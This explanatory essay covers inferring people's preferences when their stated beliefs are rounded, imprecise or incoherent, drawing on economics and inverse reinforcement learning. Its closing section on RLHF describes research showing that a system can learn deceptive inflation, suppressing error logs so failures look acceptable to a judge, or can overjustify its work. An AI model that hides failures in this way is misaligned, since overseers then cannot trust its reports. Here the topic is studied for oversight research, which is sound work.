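Rounding is the simplest reason to replace an answer with a range. A person who says 70% may mean exactly that, or anything from 65% to 75%, and one answer cannot show which. Manski and Molinari (2010) proposed inferring how a person rounds from all their answers in a survey. Someone who answers dozens of questions in multiples of ten probably rounds to tens, while someone who sometimes says 35% or 85% must round more finely.

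Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, refined this method using the Health and Retirement Study from 2002 to 2014, which contains an average of 107 such answers per person. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale. Such a person might distinguish 2% from 5% but not 52% from 55%. Only about 5% of respondents did the reverse. Rounding habits were also fairly stable, as about 80% of respondents kept the same degree of rounding or moved to an adjacent one between surveys two years apart.

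The analyst first estimates how coarsely each person rounds, with separate estimates for the middle of the scale (25% to 75%) and the ends, and for questions about health, personal finances and the economy. The analyst then replaces each answer with an interval of the corresponding width. Suppose someone answers four questions about their finances with 5%, 30%, 60% and 85%. The answers near the ends are multiples of five, so they become 2.5–7.5% and 82.5–87.5%. The answers in the middle are multiples of ten, so they become 25–35% and 55–65%. Manski and Molinari's original method did not separate the middle from the ends, so this person would have counted as rounding to fives throughout, and the 30% would have become 27.5–32.5%.

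Giustinelli and colleagues would rather make an interval too wide than too narrow, because a narrow interval may exclude what the person believes, while a wide one only makes the conclusion less precise. They therefore require at least two finely rounded answers before they treat someone as a fine rounder. The intervals allow only for rounding, so if the wording of a question inflated an answer by 20 percentage points, the person's belief would probably lie outside the interval.

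Analysts who ignore rounding can mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in preferences. Giustinelli and colleagues imagine two people who both round to the nearest 25%. One believes their chance of living past 75 is 40% and the other believes it is 60%, so both report 50%. If the second person works longer hours because they expect to live longer, an analyst who takes the answers literally may conclude that they care less about leisure.

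### People who have only a range in mind

Some people have no exact probability in mind to round. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) asked older Americans without dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it. They then asked whether the answer was exact or rounded. People who had rounded could answer again with either an exact number or a range.

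Nearly half of the respondents had imprecise probabilities. Their ranges had a median width of 20 percentage points, and about a tenth of the ranges covered 80 points or more. Educated people were less likely to round but more likely to be imprecise, so imprecision is not simply a sign of carelessness.

People who first said 50% were no more imprecise than others. In the 2008 survey, most people who said 50% about the stock market were simply unsure, but only they were asked the follow-up question. People who gave other numbers may have been just as unsure, so the survey does not contradict the first finding.

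The follow-up questions may also have changed what people thought. Nearly 30% of those who gave a number and then a range gave a range that excluded the number. People who give a range are therefore not always restating their first answer more honestly.

Even a correct range doesn't show how the person used it. Suppose the patient thinks the treatment has a 50% to 70% chance of success and declines it. A very cautious patient would judge the treatment by its worst case, 0.50, so the refusal implies u ≥ 0.50. Another patient might try to minimise their largest possible regret. The most they could lose by accepting is u − 0.50, and the most they could lose by declining is 0.70 − u, so they decline if u is at least 0.60. An optimist who judged the treatment by its best case would decline only if u were at least 0.70. An analyst who doesn't know which rule the patient followed can conclude only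 that u is at least 0.50.

### What the patient's refusal still shows

Suppose the patient's answers to other questions suggest that they round to tens. Their 70% for success then means 65% to 75%. Their 50% for failure means 45% to 55%, which implies a 45% to 55% chance of success. These intervals do not overlap, so rounding cannot explain the patient's answers. Rounding to tens can explain probabilities of two opposite events that add up to between 90% and 110%, but the patient's add up to 120%.

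The analyst might allow any p from 0.45 to 0.75, which covers both intervals and the gap between them. The refusal implies u ≥ 0.75 if p was 0.75, but only u ≥ 0.45 if p was 0.45. Since the analyst cannot rule out either value, they can conclude only that u is at least 0.45.

A second choice can give a stronger result. Suppose the patient would take the same treatment over another option with utility v. Then p is at least v. The refusal shows that u is at least p, so u is at least v, whatever p is. If the other option is a different treatment that the patient fully accepts has a 60% chance of success, then v is 0.60. The lower bound on u rises from 0.45 to 0.60, and the analyst has not used either incoherent report.

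This argument requires the patient to have used the same p in both choices. Suppose u is 0.55, and the patient thinks about success when comparing the two treatments but about failure when deciding whether to have any treatment. With a decision weight of 0.70 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, they would make both choices described above, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that u is at least 0.60. Offering a direct choice between the second treatment and the present condition would reveal the problem. The patient would take the second treatment, since 0.60 is more than 0.55, and their three choices would form a cycle.

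### Using outcomes in place of beliefs

Economists can also bound preferences from the outcomes of people's choices, without asking anyone for a probability or finding out what each person knew. They call the resulting conditions moment inequalities because they are inequalities between averages. Suppose all patients have the same u, but each knows something different about their own chances. Everyone who accepts the treatment has a p of at least u, so the average p in this group is also at least u. If patients have rational expectations, the average p should match the group's success rate. A success rate of 72% among treated patients therefore implies that u is at most 0.72. If medical records suggest that the treatment would have cured 55% of those who declined, u is at least 0.55.

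People also choose for reasons that the analyst cannot see. *Accounting for Expectational and Structural Error in Binary Choice Problems* (Dickstein and Morales, 2013) develops moment inequalities that allow for these reasons and for errors in people's forecasts. *What do Exporters Know?* (Dickstein and Morales, 2015) adds inequalities based on the odds of each choice.

Under the softmax formula, the odds of refusal are exp((u − p)/σ). This expression is convex in p, so replacing each patient's unknown p with the actual outcome, 1 for a cure and 0 for a failure, can only raise its average. The equation, which the analyst could not use because it contained p, becomes an inequality that requires data only on choices and outcomes.

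The resulting bound can be very loose. If every patient has a 60% chance of success and refuses 70% of the time, and σ is 0.1, an analyst who knew p would estimate u at 0.685, but one using the inequality could conclude only that u is at least 0.18. The bound is tighter when outcomes are usually close to what people expected, which is impossible for a treatment that either succeeds completely or fails.

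Dickstein and Morales applied their method to Chilean firms deciding whether to export to a new country. A firm that doesn't export there may face high costs of entering the market or may expect few sales. Earlier methods separated these explanations by making an assumption about what firms know. Without that assumption, the estimated fixed costs of exporting were 65–85% smaller. A later version of *What do Exporters Know?* found that larger firms know more about foreign markets, even if they have never exported. An analyst who assumed that every firm had the same information would miss this difference.

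Moment inequalities relax the assumption about what people know, but in this form they still require people to use their knowledge correctly. If every patient is 10 percentage points too optimistic, and those who accepted had an average p of 0.82 while those who declined had an average of 0.65, then u is between 0.65 and 0.82, but the analyst would report 0.55 to 0.72. Because the method ignores patients' reports, it could still work when only the reports are incoherent, but it does not correct for distortions in the beliefs behind their choices.

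### Feasible reward sets

In inverse reinforcement learning, the identified set is called the feasible reward set. It usually contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is the best possible. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the requirement that anyone behaves perfectly. They assume instead that each demonstrator (a person whose behaviour the system observes) falls short of the best possible result by at most a declared amount, ε. A reward function r stays in the set if, for every demonstrator,

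best possible reward under r − reward the demonstrator earns under r ≤ ε

With this condition, an analyst can allow for mistaken beliefs without modelling them. Suppose the true chance of success is 60%, and the analyst is confident that the patient's decision weight was within 10 percentage points of it. Such a mistake can lower the patient's expected utility by at most 0.1, so ε is 0.1. Declining has utility u, which can be at most 0.1 below the treatment's 0.6, so u is at least 0.5. The analyst doesn't need to know whether the mistake came from a false belief, an incoherent one or carelessness.

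Each new demonstrator can only remove reward functions from the set. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is certain to remove some if they spend enough time on behaviour that nobody else has shown and their ε is small enough. Suppose earlier demonstrators have covered 50 combinations of state and action, and a new one spends 20% of the time on others. An ε below 0.2/50, or 0.004, then guarantees a smaller set. This threshold is less strict than it looks, because Kim and colleagues scale all the rewards to add up to 1, which makes individual rewards small too. They also prove that demonstrators can together rule out every seriously wrong reward function, even if no single demonstrator is close to optimal.

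Kim and colleagues tested the method with simulated travellers on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each traveller knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best route fell short under the inferred rewards, and this shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one traveller to 0.043 with 20. With a standard noisy-rational method it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their mistakes. In a second test, with a language model and demonstrators who each understood one of five arithmetic tools, the learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. The standard method did so 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

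These results are impressive, but they concern a single reward function that Kim and colleagues selected from each set. Some selection is unavoidable, because every set includes a function that gives all actions the same reward, which is useless for choosing between them. They selected the function under which the demonstrators most outperformed a deliberately poor baseline. This works well when the demonstrators are clearly better than the baseline, but it relies on an assumption that does not follow from the bounds.

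The guarantees also depend on the declared values of ε. If a patient's choice was 0.2 worse than the best option and the analyst declared 0.1, the set might exclude the patient's real utilities. Kim and colleagues suggest that analysts who don't know ε start with a generous value and reduce it while monitoring performance. This may produce a useful system, but it no longer guarantees that the set contains the true reward.

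Combining demonstrators in this way also assumes that they all want the same thing. That is true of travellers heading for the same square, but we can infer little from one patient's refusal about how much another minds being ill. Combining several choices by the same patient would be safer.

### Predictions that hold across the whole set

Analysts often estimate people's utilities only to predict what they will do. In a Danish study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences to predict the effects of a lower tax on new cars. A prediction can be exact even when the preferences behind it are uncertain, as long as all the preferences in the identified set lead to the same prediction.

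The earlier comparison between a patient who wants a cure and a patient who merely enjoys being treated shows how this can happen. Both value the treatment at 0.5 and their present condition at 0.6. With σ at 0.1, both accept 27% of the time. If the hospital offered each a payment worth 0.1 for accepting, both would accept half the time, so the analyst could predict the effect without knowing which patient was which. But if the treatment's chance of success rose from 50% to 95%, the patient who wants a cure would accept 97% of the time, while the patient who enjoys being treated would still accept only 27% of the time.

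The same holds for longer series of choices if the analyst knows people's beliefs, their discount factor and σ. The reward functions that fit the original choices then differ only by reward shaping, which adds reward early and takes it back later. These adjustments still cancel when a known payment is added to an action, so all of these reward functions predict the same behaviour. Their predictions can differ if the chances of reaching each state change, because the adjustments depended on the old chances.

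When beliefs are unknown as well, some predictions remain much tighter than others. Suppose a large group of patients gives the same two reports, shares the same p and u, and refuses the treatment 70% of the time. With σ at 0.1, u is about 0.085 higher than p. If p is between 0.45 and 0.75, the analyst can make these predictions:

| Change to the offer | Predicted share who accept |
|---|---|
| A payment worth 0.1 to everyone who accepts | 54% |
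| A refund worth 0.1 if the treatment fails | 35% to 43% |
| A different treatment with an agreed 65% chance of success | 14% to 76% |

The payment has the same value whatever patients believe. The refund is worth more to pessimists, but the difference is small because the refund is small. For the new treatment, the analyst needs to know u itself, and the range is too wide to be of much use.

### When the set is too wide, too narrow or empty

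A prediction of 14% to 76% hardly helps a hospital decide whether to offer the new treatment. A point estimate would be more precise, but here most of that precision would come from the analyst's choice of p. Adding assumptions one at a time at least shows how much each one narrows the range. It does not settle how to act when the range remains wide.

Better questions can narrow the set without stronger assumptions. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, Manski (1989) examined surveys that ask people whether they expect to do something and allow only "yes" or "no". If people have rational expectations and answer with the more likely outcome, "yes" means a chance of at least 50%. When 43% of young men said they expected to be taking academic courses a year later, the share who would do so could have been anywhere from 22% to 72%. Under the same assumption about expectations,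 asking each of them for a percentage would have replaced this range with a single figure. For the patient, the coin gambles described earlier would narrow u to between 0.5625 and 0.625.

An empty set means that at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Manski's assumptions imply that at least half of the people who say "yes" should do what they expected. Among men who expected to be working, 80% were. But only about 16% of the people who expected to take vocational courses did so. An unexpected event that affected everyone could have caused this, but Manski saw no obvious candidate. The result doesn't show whether people had inaccurate expectations or interpreted the question differently, but it is a reason not to rely on both assumptions together.

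A very narrow set can be more dangerous, because the set can shrink as the reports become less coherent, making the estimate look more precise. For example, three patients might round to the nearest 10% and all give success a 70% chance, which implies a p between 0.65 and 0.75. The first gives failure a 30% chance, which implies the same interval. The second gives failure a 40% chance, which implies a p between 0.55 and 0.65. The second patient's two intervals meet only at 0.65, so the analyst would conclude that p is exactly 0.65. The third gives failure a 50% chance, and no value of p fits both reports.

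Moment inequalities can fail in the same way. Suppose every patient has a 60% chance of success, but half act as if it were 50% and half as if it were 70%. If u is 0.65, the optimists accept and the pessimists decline. The treatment cures 60% of those who accept, so the analyst infers that u is at most 0.60. It would also have cured 60% of those who declined, so the analyst infers that u is at least 0.60. Together, these bounds put u at exactly 0.60, even though it is 0.65 and the patients' beliefs are correct on average.

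Showing how the set grows as the assumptions loosen makes such failures easier to spot. For the patient who said 70% and 50%, the analyst could vary the largest error allowed in each report, including rounding:

| Largest error in each report | Possible values of p | What the refusal implies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | None | Nothing |
| 10 points | 0.60 | u ≥ 0.60 |
| 15 points | 0.55 to 0.65 | u ≥ 0.55 |
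| 20 points | 0.50 to 0.70 | u ≥ 0.50 |
| 25 points | 0.45 to 0.75 | u ≥ 0.45 |

Allowing an error of only 10 points, the smallest that reconciles the two reports, gives the same answer as the least-squares repair, with no better evidence that the patient acted on it. Repeating the questions could help the analyst choose a row, but it would reveal only the errors that vary from one reply to the next.

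## Can a model of bounded rationality recover beliefs and preferences together?

A model of how a person judges and chooses can recover their beliefs and preferences together only if some of the data depend on the beliefs and not on the unknown preferences. Without such data, the results depend mostly on the analyst's assumptions. Bounds avoid this problem by allowing every belief within a range, but they can leave u, the utility of the patient's present condition, very uncertain. A bounded-rationality model instead specifies how the patient forms a belief and acts on it. Most of these models allow false beliefs but not incoherent ones.

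### The joint likelihood

The analyst describes two processes, one that turns a belief b into reports and one that turns b and u into choices. If the errors in the two processes are independent, the probability of all the data is

P(reports, choices | b, u) = P(reports | b, τ) × P(choices | b, u, σ)

where τ and σ are the amounts of noise in reports and choices. The analyst can look for the values that make this product largest, or multiply it by a prior and calculate how probable each combination of values is. The formula fails if the patient adjusts a report to justify a refusal, because the report then depends on the choice as well as on b.

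Suppose first that the patient has a single coherent belief p and that both reports are equally noisy. Then the most likely value of p is 0.6, as in the least-squares repair. If patients like this one refuse 70% of the time and σ is 0.1, u is 0.085 higher than p, or about 0.685.

The patient may instead have two separate impressions, one from thinking about success and one from thinking about failure. A simple model makes the decision weight for success a mixture of the two:

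w = k × 0.7 + (1 − k) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.2k

Here k is the share of the weight that comes from thinking about success. Failure gets 1 − w, so the weights in any one choice add up to 1 and the zero point of utility doesn't matter. But the reports no longer determine the weight. Every k from 0 to 1 fits the reports and refusals equally well, with u = 0.585 + 0.2k. The analyst needs another kind of data to find k.

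| Data | What they reveal |
|---|---|
| Reports of 70% and 50% | w is between 0.5 and 0.7 |
| A refusal rate of 70% | u is 0.085 above w, if σ is 0.1 |
| The price of a bet on success | w, and therefore k |
| Choices between treatments with agreed chances | σ, and u if patients really accept those chances |

For a series of actions, *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a similar formula. The analyst starts with a prior over the person's goal and initial belief, then multiplies in two probabilities at each step: that of the action given the current belief and goal, and that of the next belief given what has happened. To keep the calculation manageable, the paper assumes that the person knows the environment perfectly, which rules out false beliefs.

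### Inferring everything from a few actions

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early model that allowed for false beliefs. Simulated people walk around a small grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Each person has a utility for each place, beliefs about which places are open, some noise in their choices and possibly a tendency to give in to temptation. The model produces temptation by dividing the utility of anything d steps away by 1 + cd, where c measures impatience, so a person may choose a nearby donut shop over a better meal further away. Only some of the simulated people foresee this temptation and plan around it.

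A person takes a long route to the cafe, past the noodle shop, which is closed. They may have been avoiding the donuts on the shorter route, or they may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. The second explanation requires that they strongly liked noodles and believed the shop was open. If they thought it was closed, the route is no evidence of how much they like noodles. The model therefore has to infer the belief and the utility together, and it produces a probability distribution over combinations of the two.

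In another test, a person ate donuts on two days and went to the cafe on the third. A model without temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe and had given in to temptation twice. They showed the same three days to 50 people, and 54% agreed that the person preferred the cafe, which is too close to half to support the model strongly. Agreement with human judges is also a weak standard, since the judges could be wrong too, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs alternatives to it.

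### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

A safer approach is to learn how someone thinks when the analyst already knows what they want. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people act nearly optimally given what they expect their actions to do, even if those expectations are wrong. Their method first finds the expectations that best explain a person's actions on tasks with known rewards, then uses them to infer rewards on new tasks.

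The first stage needs several tasks. With only one task, the analyst could explain any action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. This explanation fails when the person takes the same action on the way to different goals.

Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft between two flags. Reddy and colleagues knew where each player was trying to land, so they could look for the game physics under which the player's actions made the most sense. The best-fitting physics was slower than the real game, which matched the players' habit of braking too late and crashing. Software then replaced each action with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players crashed less and landed between the flags more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75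 to 5.25.

This suggests that the inferred beliefs were roughly right, but the assistance also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues tested the second stage, inferring unknown rewards, only on simulated people on a grid. There, learning the beliefs first worked well, while estimating beliefs and rewards together did much worse, though still better than chance.

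In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's whole way of planning without specifying which biases it might contain. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A noisy-rational model can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

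Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning the rewards and an unrestricted planner together, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that they knew the rewards in some tasks or that the person was close to optimal. With known rewards, they trained a neural network on 7,000 examples to imitate the person's planning, then searched for the rewards that made the network reproduce the person's behaviour in 1,000 other tasks. Without known rewards, they first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

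They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people and measured how much of the available reward a system would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

| What the method assumes | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Known rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| A person close to optimal | 86.4% |
| A noisy-rational person | 79.7% |
| A perfectly rational person | 67.0% |
| None of these | 2.6% |

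The overall averages overstate how well learned planning handled false beliefs. Four of the simulated people overestimated or underestimated the probability of the most likely result. For these four, the learned planner with known rewards averaged about 85%, while the better of the two standard assumptions in each case, perfect or noisy rationality, averaged about 88%. The learned planner gained most with people who were both impatient and noisy.

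The network's imprecision also lowered performance. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planner achieved 98.1%, compared with 86–87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that analysts need something between a purely data-driven planner and a fixed list of biases. For the patient, the analyst has far fewer than 7,000 examples, so a short list of plausible biases is the only realistic option.

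### When a bias makes choices more informative

Noisy choices can reveal more about what someone wants than perfectly rational ones. Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of success and u is either 0.8 or 0.9. A perfectly rational patient always refuses either way, so the analyst can't tell which value is right. A noisy patient with σ = 0.1 refuses 88% of the time if u is 0.8 and 95% of the time if it is 0.9, so the analyst can tell the two values apart after seeing enough choices.

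Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that the same can be true of systematic biases. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including impatience, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and gave the analyst the correct model of each. In small random decision problems, all but one of the biases, at some strength, made the rewards easier to infer, and strong optimism helped most.

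A driving simulation shows why. Each driver had one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whichever one they had, so watching them removed only 0.3% of the analyst's uncertainty about which it was. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half of the uncertainty.

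The benefit depends on having roughly the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as noisy-rational, the inferences could be worse than the prior, so the analyst would have done better to ignore the data. In many cases, an analyst who identified the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues needed to know the true rewards, so they simulated all the people in these tests. With a real patient, nobody could tell the analyst which kind of bias to model.

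### Choosing between outcomes

The methods so far infer what people want from what they do. If people can compare descriptions of what happens, the analyst may not need to know their beliefs at all. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider someone who watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. They assume that the person scores each clip by

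Σ r(s, a) + V(final state)

The first term adds up the rewards during the clip, and V is how well the person expects things to go afterwards. The analyst estimates r and V together without restricting V, so a false belief about the future affects V but not r.

Suppose a robot should reach treasure to its right. A person who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer a clip of the robot moving left. Under an earlier model that assumes correct beliefs, this preference would imply that the person wants the robot to go left. Marklund and Van Roy's model would instead give the left edge a high V, because the person thinks that edge is close to the treasure.

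They simulated two people with the same goal on a 5-by-5 grid, only one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. The method recovered nearly the same rewards from both, but needed about 15,000 choices to do so accurately. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because V then cancels. The patient could similarly choose between three months of illness followed by a cure and one month of severe side effects followed by the same cure. Their beliefs about the future after the cure, or about whether the treatment works, would not affect the choice.

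This gives the analyst information that a refusal doesn't. A person who refuses a treatment hasn't seen what it would have done, so the analyst learns only that the gamble seemed worse than the status quo. Marklund and Van Roy point out that their method works because people can partly see from each clip whether their goals are being met.

### Limited attention and unfinished learning

More recent models derive false beliefs from limits on what people notice. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025), a driver plans as if the road contained only the objects they attend to. Attending to an object takes effort, so a sensible driver ignores a parked car that isn't in the way. Drivers also have habits, such as ignoring ice because they learned to drive in a warm place. The method infers these habits from how they drive.

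With 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered the habits concerning ice and traffic cones well. It was less accurate for parked cars, because hitting one carried such a large penalty that drivers paid attention to them whatever their habits. In a more realistic simulator with scenes from real roads, about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough. Standard inverse reinforcement learning accounted for a driver who overlooked ice by adding a reward for driving on it. The resulting policy was more erratic than the real driver and sometimes failed to reach the destination. But Banerjee and colleagues assumed they knew the drivers' goals, and left inferring goals and attention together to future work.

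Other people act on mistaken beliefs because they are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer in the meantime in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Suppose someone with a chronic illness tries different painkillers, and we assume only that, over time, their average result approaches that of the best single drug. We can then learn which drug is best for them, but not how much they like the others, because someone who always takes the same drug may find the rest useless or almost as good.

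The observer can learn much more if the person follows the softmax formula and their estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The observer can then infer how much the person likes each drug from how often they choose it, with an average error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices. The guarantee is weak for drugs that the person rarely takes. It also doesn't cover lasting mistakes, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the person eventually learns the truth, which a patient who faces a decision only once has no chance to do.

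### Which models allow incoherent beliefs

Most of these models can't represent incoherent beliefs. Evans and colleagues give each person a probability distribution and update it by Bayes' rule. Reddy and colleagues look for a single set of game physics. Chan and colleagues distort the true probabilities but then rescale them to add up to 1. One of their models raises each probability to a power. With a power of 0.5, chances of 60% and 40% become 0.77 and 0.63, which are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. Rescaling turns them into 55% and 45%.

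Shah and colleagues' network is flexible enough to imitate someone with incoherent beliefs, but it learns only how rewards lead to actions and doesn't estimate the beliefs separately. None of their simulated people had incoherent beliefs.

Marklund and Van Roy come closest to allowing incoherence. Their main theorem assumes that the person judges each clip by a single coherent forecast of what would follow. To cover someone who ignores the future, they add an imaginary state in which nothing more happens. The same construction works for any values V that the person attaches to the clips' final states, if we also imagine a final action that gives reward V and leads to the imaginary state. These values can therefore come from incoherent beliefs, as long as the person attaches only one to each final state. The method would still fail for someone whose value for a state depended on how the analyst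 described it.

Above all, a model of incoherent judgment needs to include that dependence on description. A model based on support theory would need a separate weight for each description and a rule for which descriptions a person has in mind when they choose. The formula w = 0.5 + 0.2k is about the simplest such rule.

Limited attention could explain where such weights come from. Banerjee and colleagues' drivers decide once, at the start of each trip, what to attend to. Suppose the patient instead decided this separately for each question. Asked about success, they might overlook the risk of relapse and put the chances of success and failure at 70% and 30%. Asked about failure, they might remember it and put both at 50%. Each pair of probabilities is coherent, but the patient reports 70% for success from the first pair and 50% for failure from the second, which add up to 120%.

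A model with separate weights could also correct the mistake about the two clinics with different leaflets, where patients refused the same treatment 38% and 82% of the time. If patients at both clinics have the same u and σ is 0.1, their weights for success are u + 0.05 and u − 0.15. The analyst would attribute the difference in refusals to the leaflets, which changed the weight by 0.2, but would still need to measure the weight at one of the clinics to find u.

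### Bets that reveal beliefs

Economists have a way to measure such weights without asking for a probability. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose that the analyst first make a weak assumption about preferences, such as that people prefer more money to less. The analyst then infers people's beliefs from their bets and compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, the analyst looks for a general theory of the mistake and uses it to infer preferences from other choices.

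For example, suppose someone's bets imply a 55% chance of tails after a fair coin has landed heads six times in a row, and a 45% chance of tails after six tails. It is much more plausible that they believe the other side is "due" than that they simply enjoy betting on a change. Now suppose that after six heads they would rather get blueberries for tails and huckleberries for heads than the reverse. If they think tails is more likely, they must prefer blueberries. An analyst who attributed the bets to a taste for change couldn't infer which fruit they prefer.

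Köszegi and Rabin measure the belief by having people choose between two bets at a randomly drawn price r between 0 and 1. A bet on the event gives them a chance of 1 − r of winning $1 if it happens. A bet against it gives them a chance of r of winning $1 if it doesn't. The prize is always $1, so it doesn't matter how people feel about larger and smaller sums. Someone with weights w₁ for the event and w₂ for its opposite prefers the first bet as long as (1 − r)w₁ is greater than rw₂, and switches when

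r = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)

For coherent beliefs, the switch point equals the probability of the event. If the patient's weights were 0.7 for success and 0.5 for failure, the switch would come at 0.7/1.2, or about 0.583. The method would therefore normalize the weights, and the analyst would see a coherent belief that the patient didn't have. Having the patient price a bet on success and a bet on failure separately, each against a sure amount, would expose the incoherence.

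### A bet for the patient

Suppose the patient values a small bet on success at 62% of its prize, so a bet paying $10 is worth $6.20 to them. The decision weight is then 0.62, which makes k equal to 0.6. With a 70% refusal rate and σ at 0.1, u is 0.62 + 0.085, or about 0.705. The analyst would then predict that 37% of such patients accept a treatment with an agreed 65% chance of success. Without the bet, the same model allows any acceptance rate from 21% to 66%.

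The two reports hardly affect this calculation, because the bet gives the weight directly. They confirm that 0.62 is within the expected range, and they matter more if the price is unreliable. If the price has a typical error of 10 percentage points, and the analyst considers every k from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the weight falls to 0.606 and the estimate of u falls to 0.69.

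The estimate of 0.705 relies on three assumptions beyond the value of σ:

- The patient values small sums in proportion to their size.
- Money is worth as much to the patient after a failed treatment as after a successful one.
- The patient uses the same weight for the bet and for the treatment.

If one of them is false and the others hold, the same data imply a different u:

| What is true instead | Weight used for the treatment | u |
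|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 0.62 | 0.705 |
| The value of money rises with its square root | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Money is worth 1.5 times as much after a success | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| The patient bets with k = 0.6 but refuses with k = 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.625 |

The first assumption is the easiest to avoid. As in Neth's method, the patient could compare the bet with a lottery for the same prize. If they are indifferent when the lottery offers a 62% chance of winning, the bet's weight is 0.62 regardless of how they value money, provided that they give the lottery's 62% chance a weight of 0.62.

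Köszegi and Rabin warn that the second assumption can fail, which is likely when people already have a stake in the event. An investor who bets on the stock market may care more about money if the market falls. A patient has an even bigger stake in their own recovery. And if they refuse the treatment, nobody will find out whether it would have worked, so the analyst can't settle the bet. A bet on whether the treatment works for the next person to have it would solve both problems, but only if the patient thinks their own chances are the same.

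The third assumption is the most doubtful for someone with incoherent beliefs. A bet on success draws attention to success, while a conversation about having the treatment may focus on what could go wrong. The analyst could describe the bet in the doctor's words and also ask the patient to price a bet on failure. If the patient values that bet at 38% of its prize, they are at least consistent across bets. If they value it at 50%, the weight depends on the description, and the analyst must find out which description the patient had in mind when refusing.

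## Do mistaken beliefs distort rewards learned from human feedback?

Mistaken beliefs can distort the rewards that an AI system learns from human feedback. An analyst who misjudges u, the utility of the patient's present condition, gets a wrong estimate, but when a developer makes the same mistake, the system is trained to act on it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, such as two answers or two clips of a robot. The developer fits a reward model that scores each output, usually by assuming that people's choices follow the softmax formula, with scores in place of expected utilities. The developer then trains the system to produce high-scoring outputs.

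The formula has no separate term for the judge's beliefs, but judges often have to guess what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and rewarded it. Judges may also have to guess what the system is capable of, or what would happen after a clip ends.

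If a treatment's true chance of success is 60%, patients with a u of 0.65 who act on a 70% chance usually choose it, even though it is worse for them than their present condition. If such patients judged whether an assistant should book the treatment or do nothing, the reward model would score booking higher, and the trained assistant would book it.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

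In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that a judge forms a probability distribution over everything that might have happened and compares outputs by their expected reward under that distribution. If the developer doesn't account for these beliefs, the reward model learns how good an output looks to the judge rather than how good it is.

In their examples, a system installs software and the judge sees only a log. In one, the system can suppress error messages, so a failed installation produces the same log as no attempt. If the judge thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, the system learns to suppress the errors. In the other, a successful installation leaves no message unless the system turns on detailed logging, which the judge finds tedious. If the judge underestimates the chance that a missing message means success, the system learns to produce detailed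 logs anyway.

Lang and colleagues describe two problems. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better by making the judge overestimate it more. In overjustification, the system does worse in order to stop the judge from underestimating it. They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if the behaviour that looks best is not truly best and the truly best behaviour does not look best. The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always produce the same observations.

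The proof is mostly subtraction. For any way of behaving,

how good it looks − how good it is = average overestimate − average underestimate

If one system looks better than another but is worse, the left side is larger for the first system, so its average overestimate must be larger or its average underestimate smaller.

### Correcting for what the judge believes

A developer who knows the judge's beliefs can include them in the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated judges in four versions of the installation tasks. The standard method learned the wrong action in all four. The method that was given the judge's exact beliefs learned the right action in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck.

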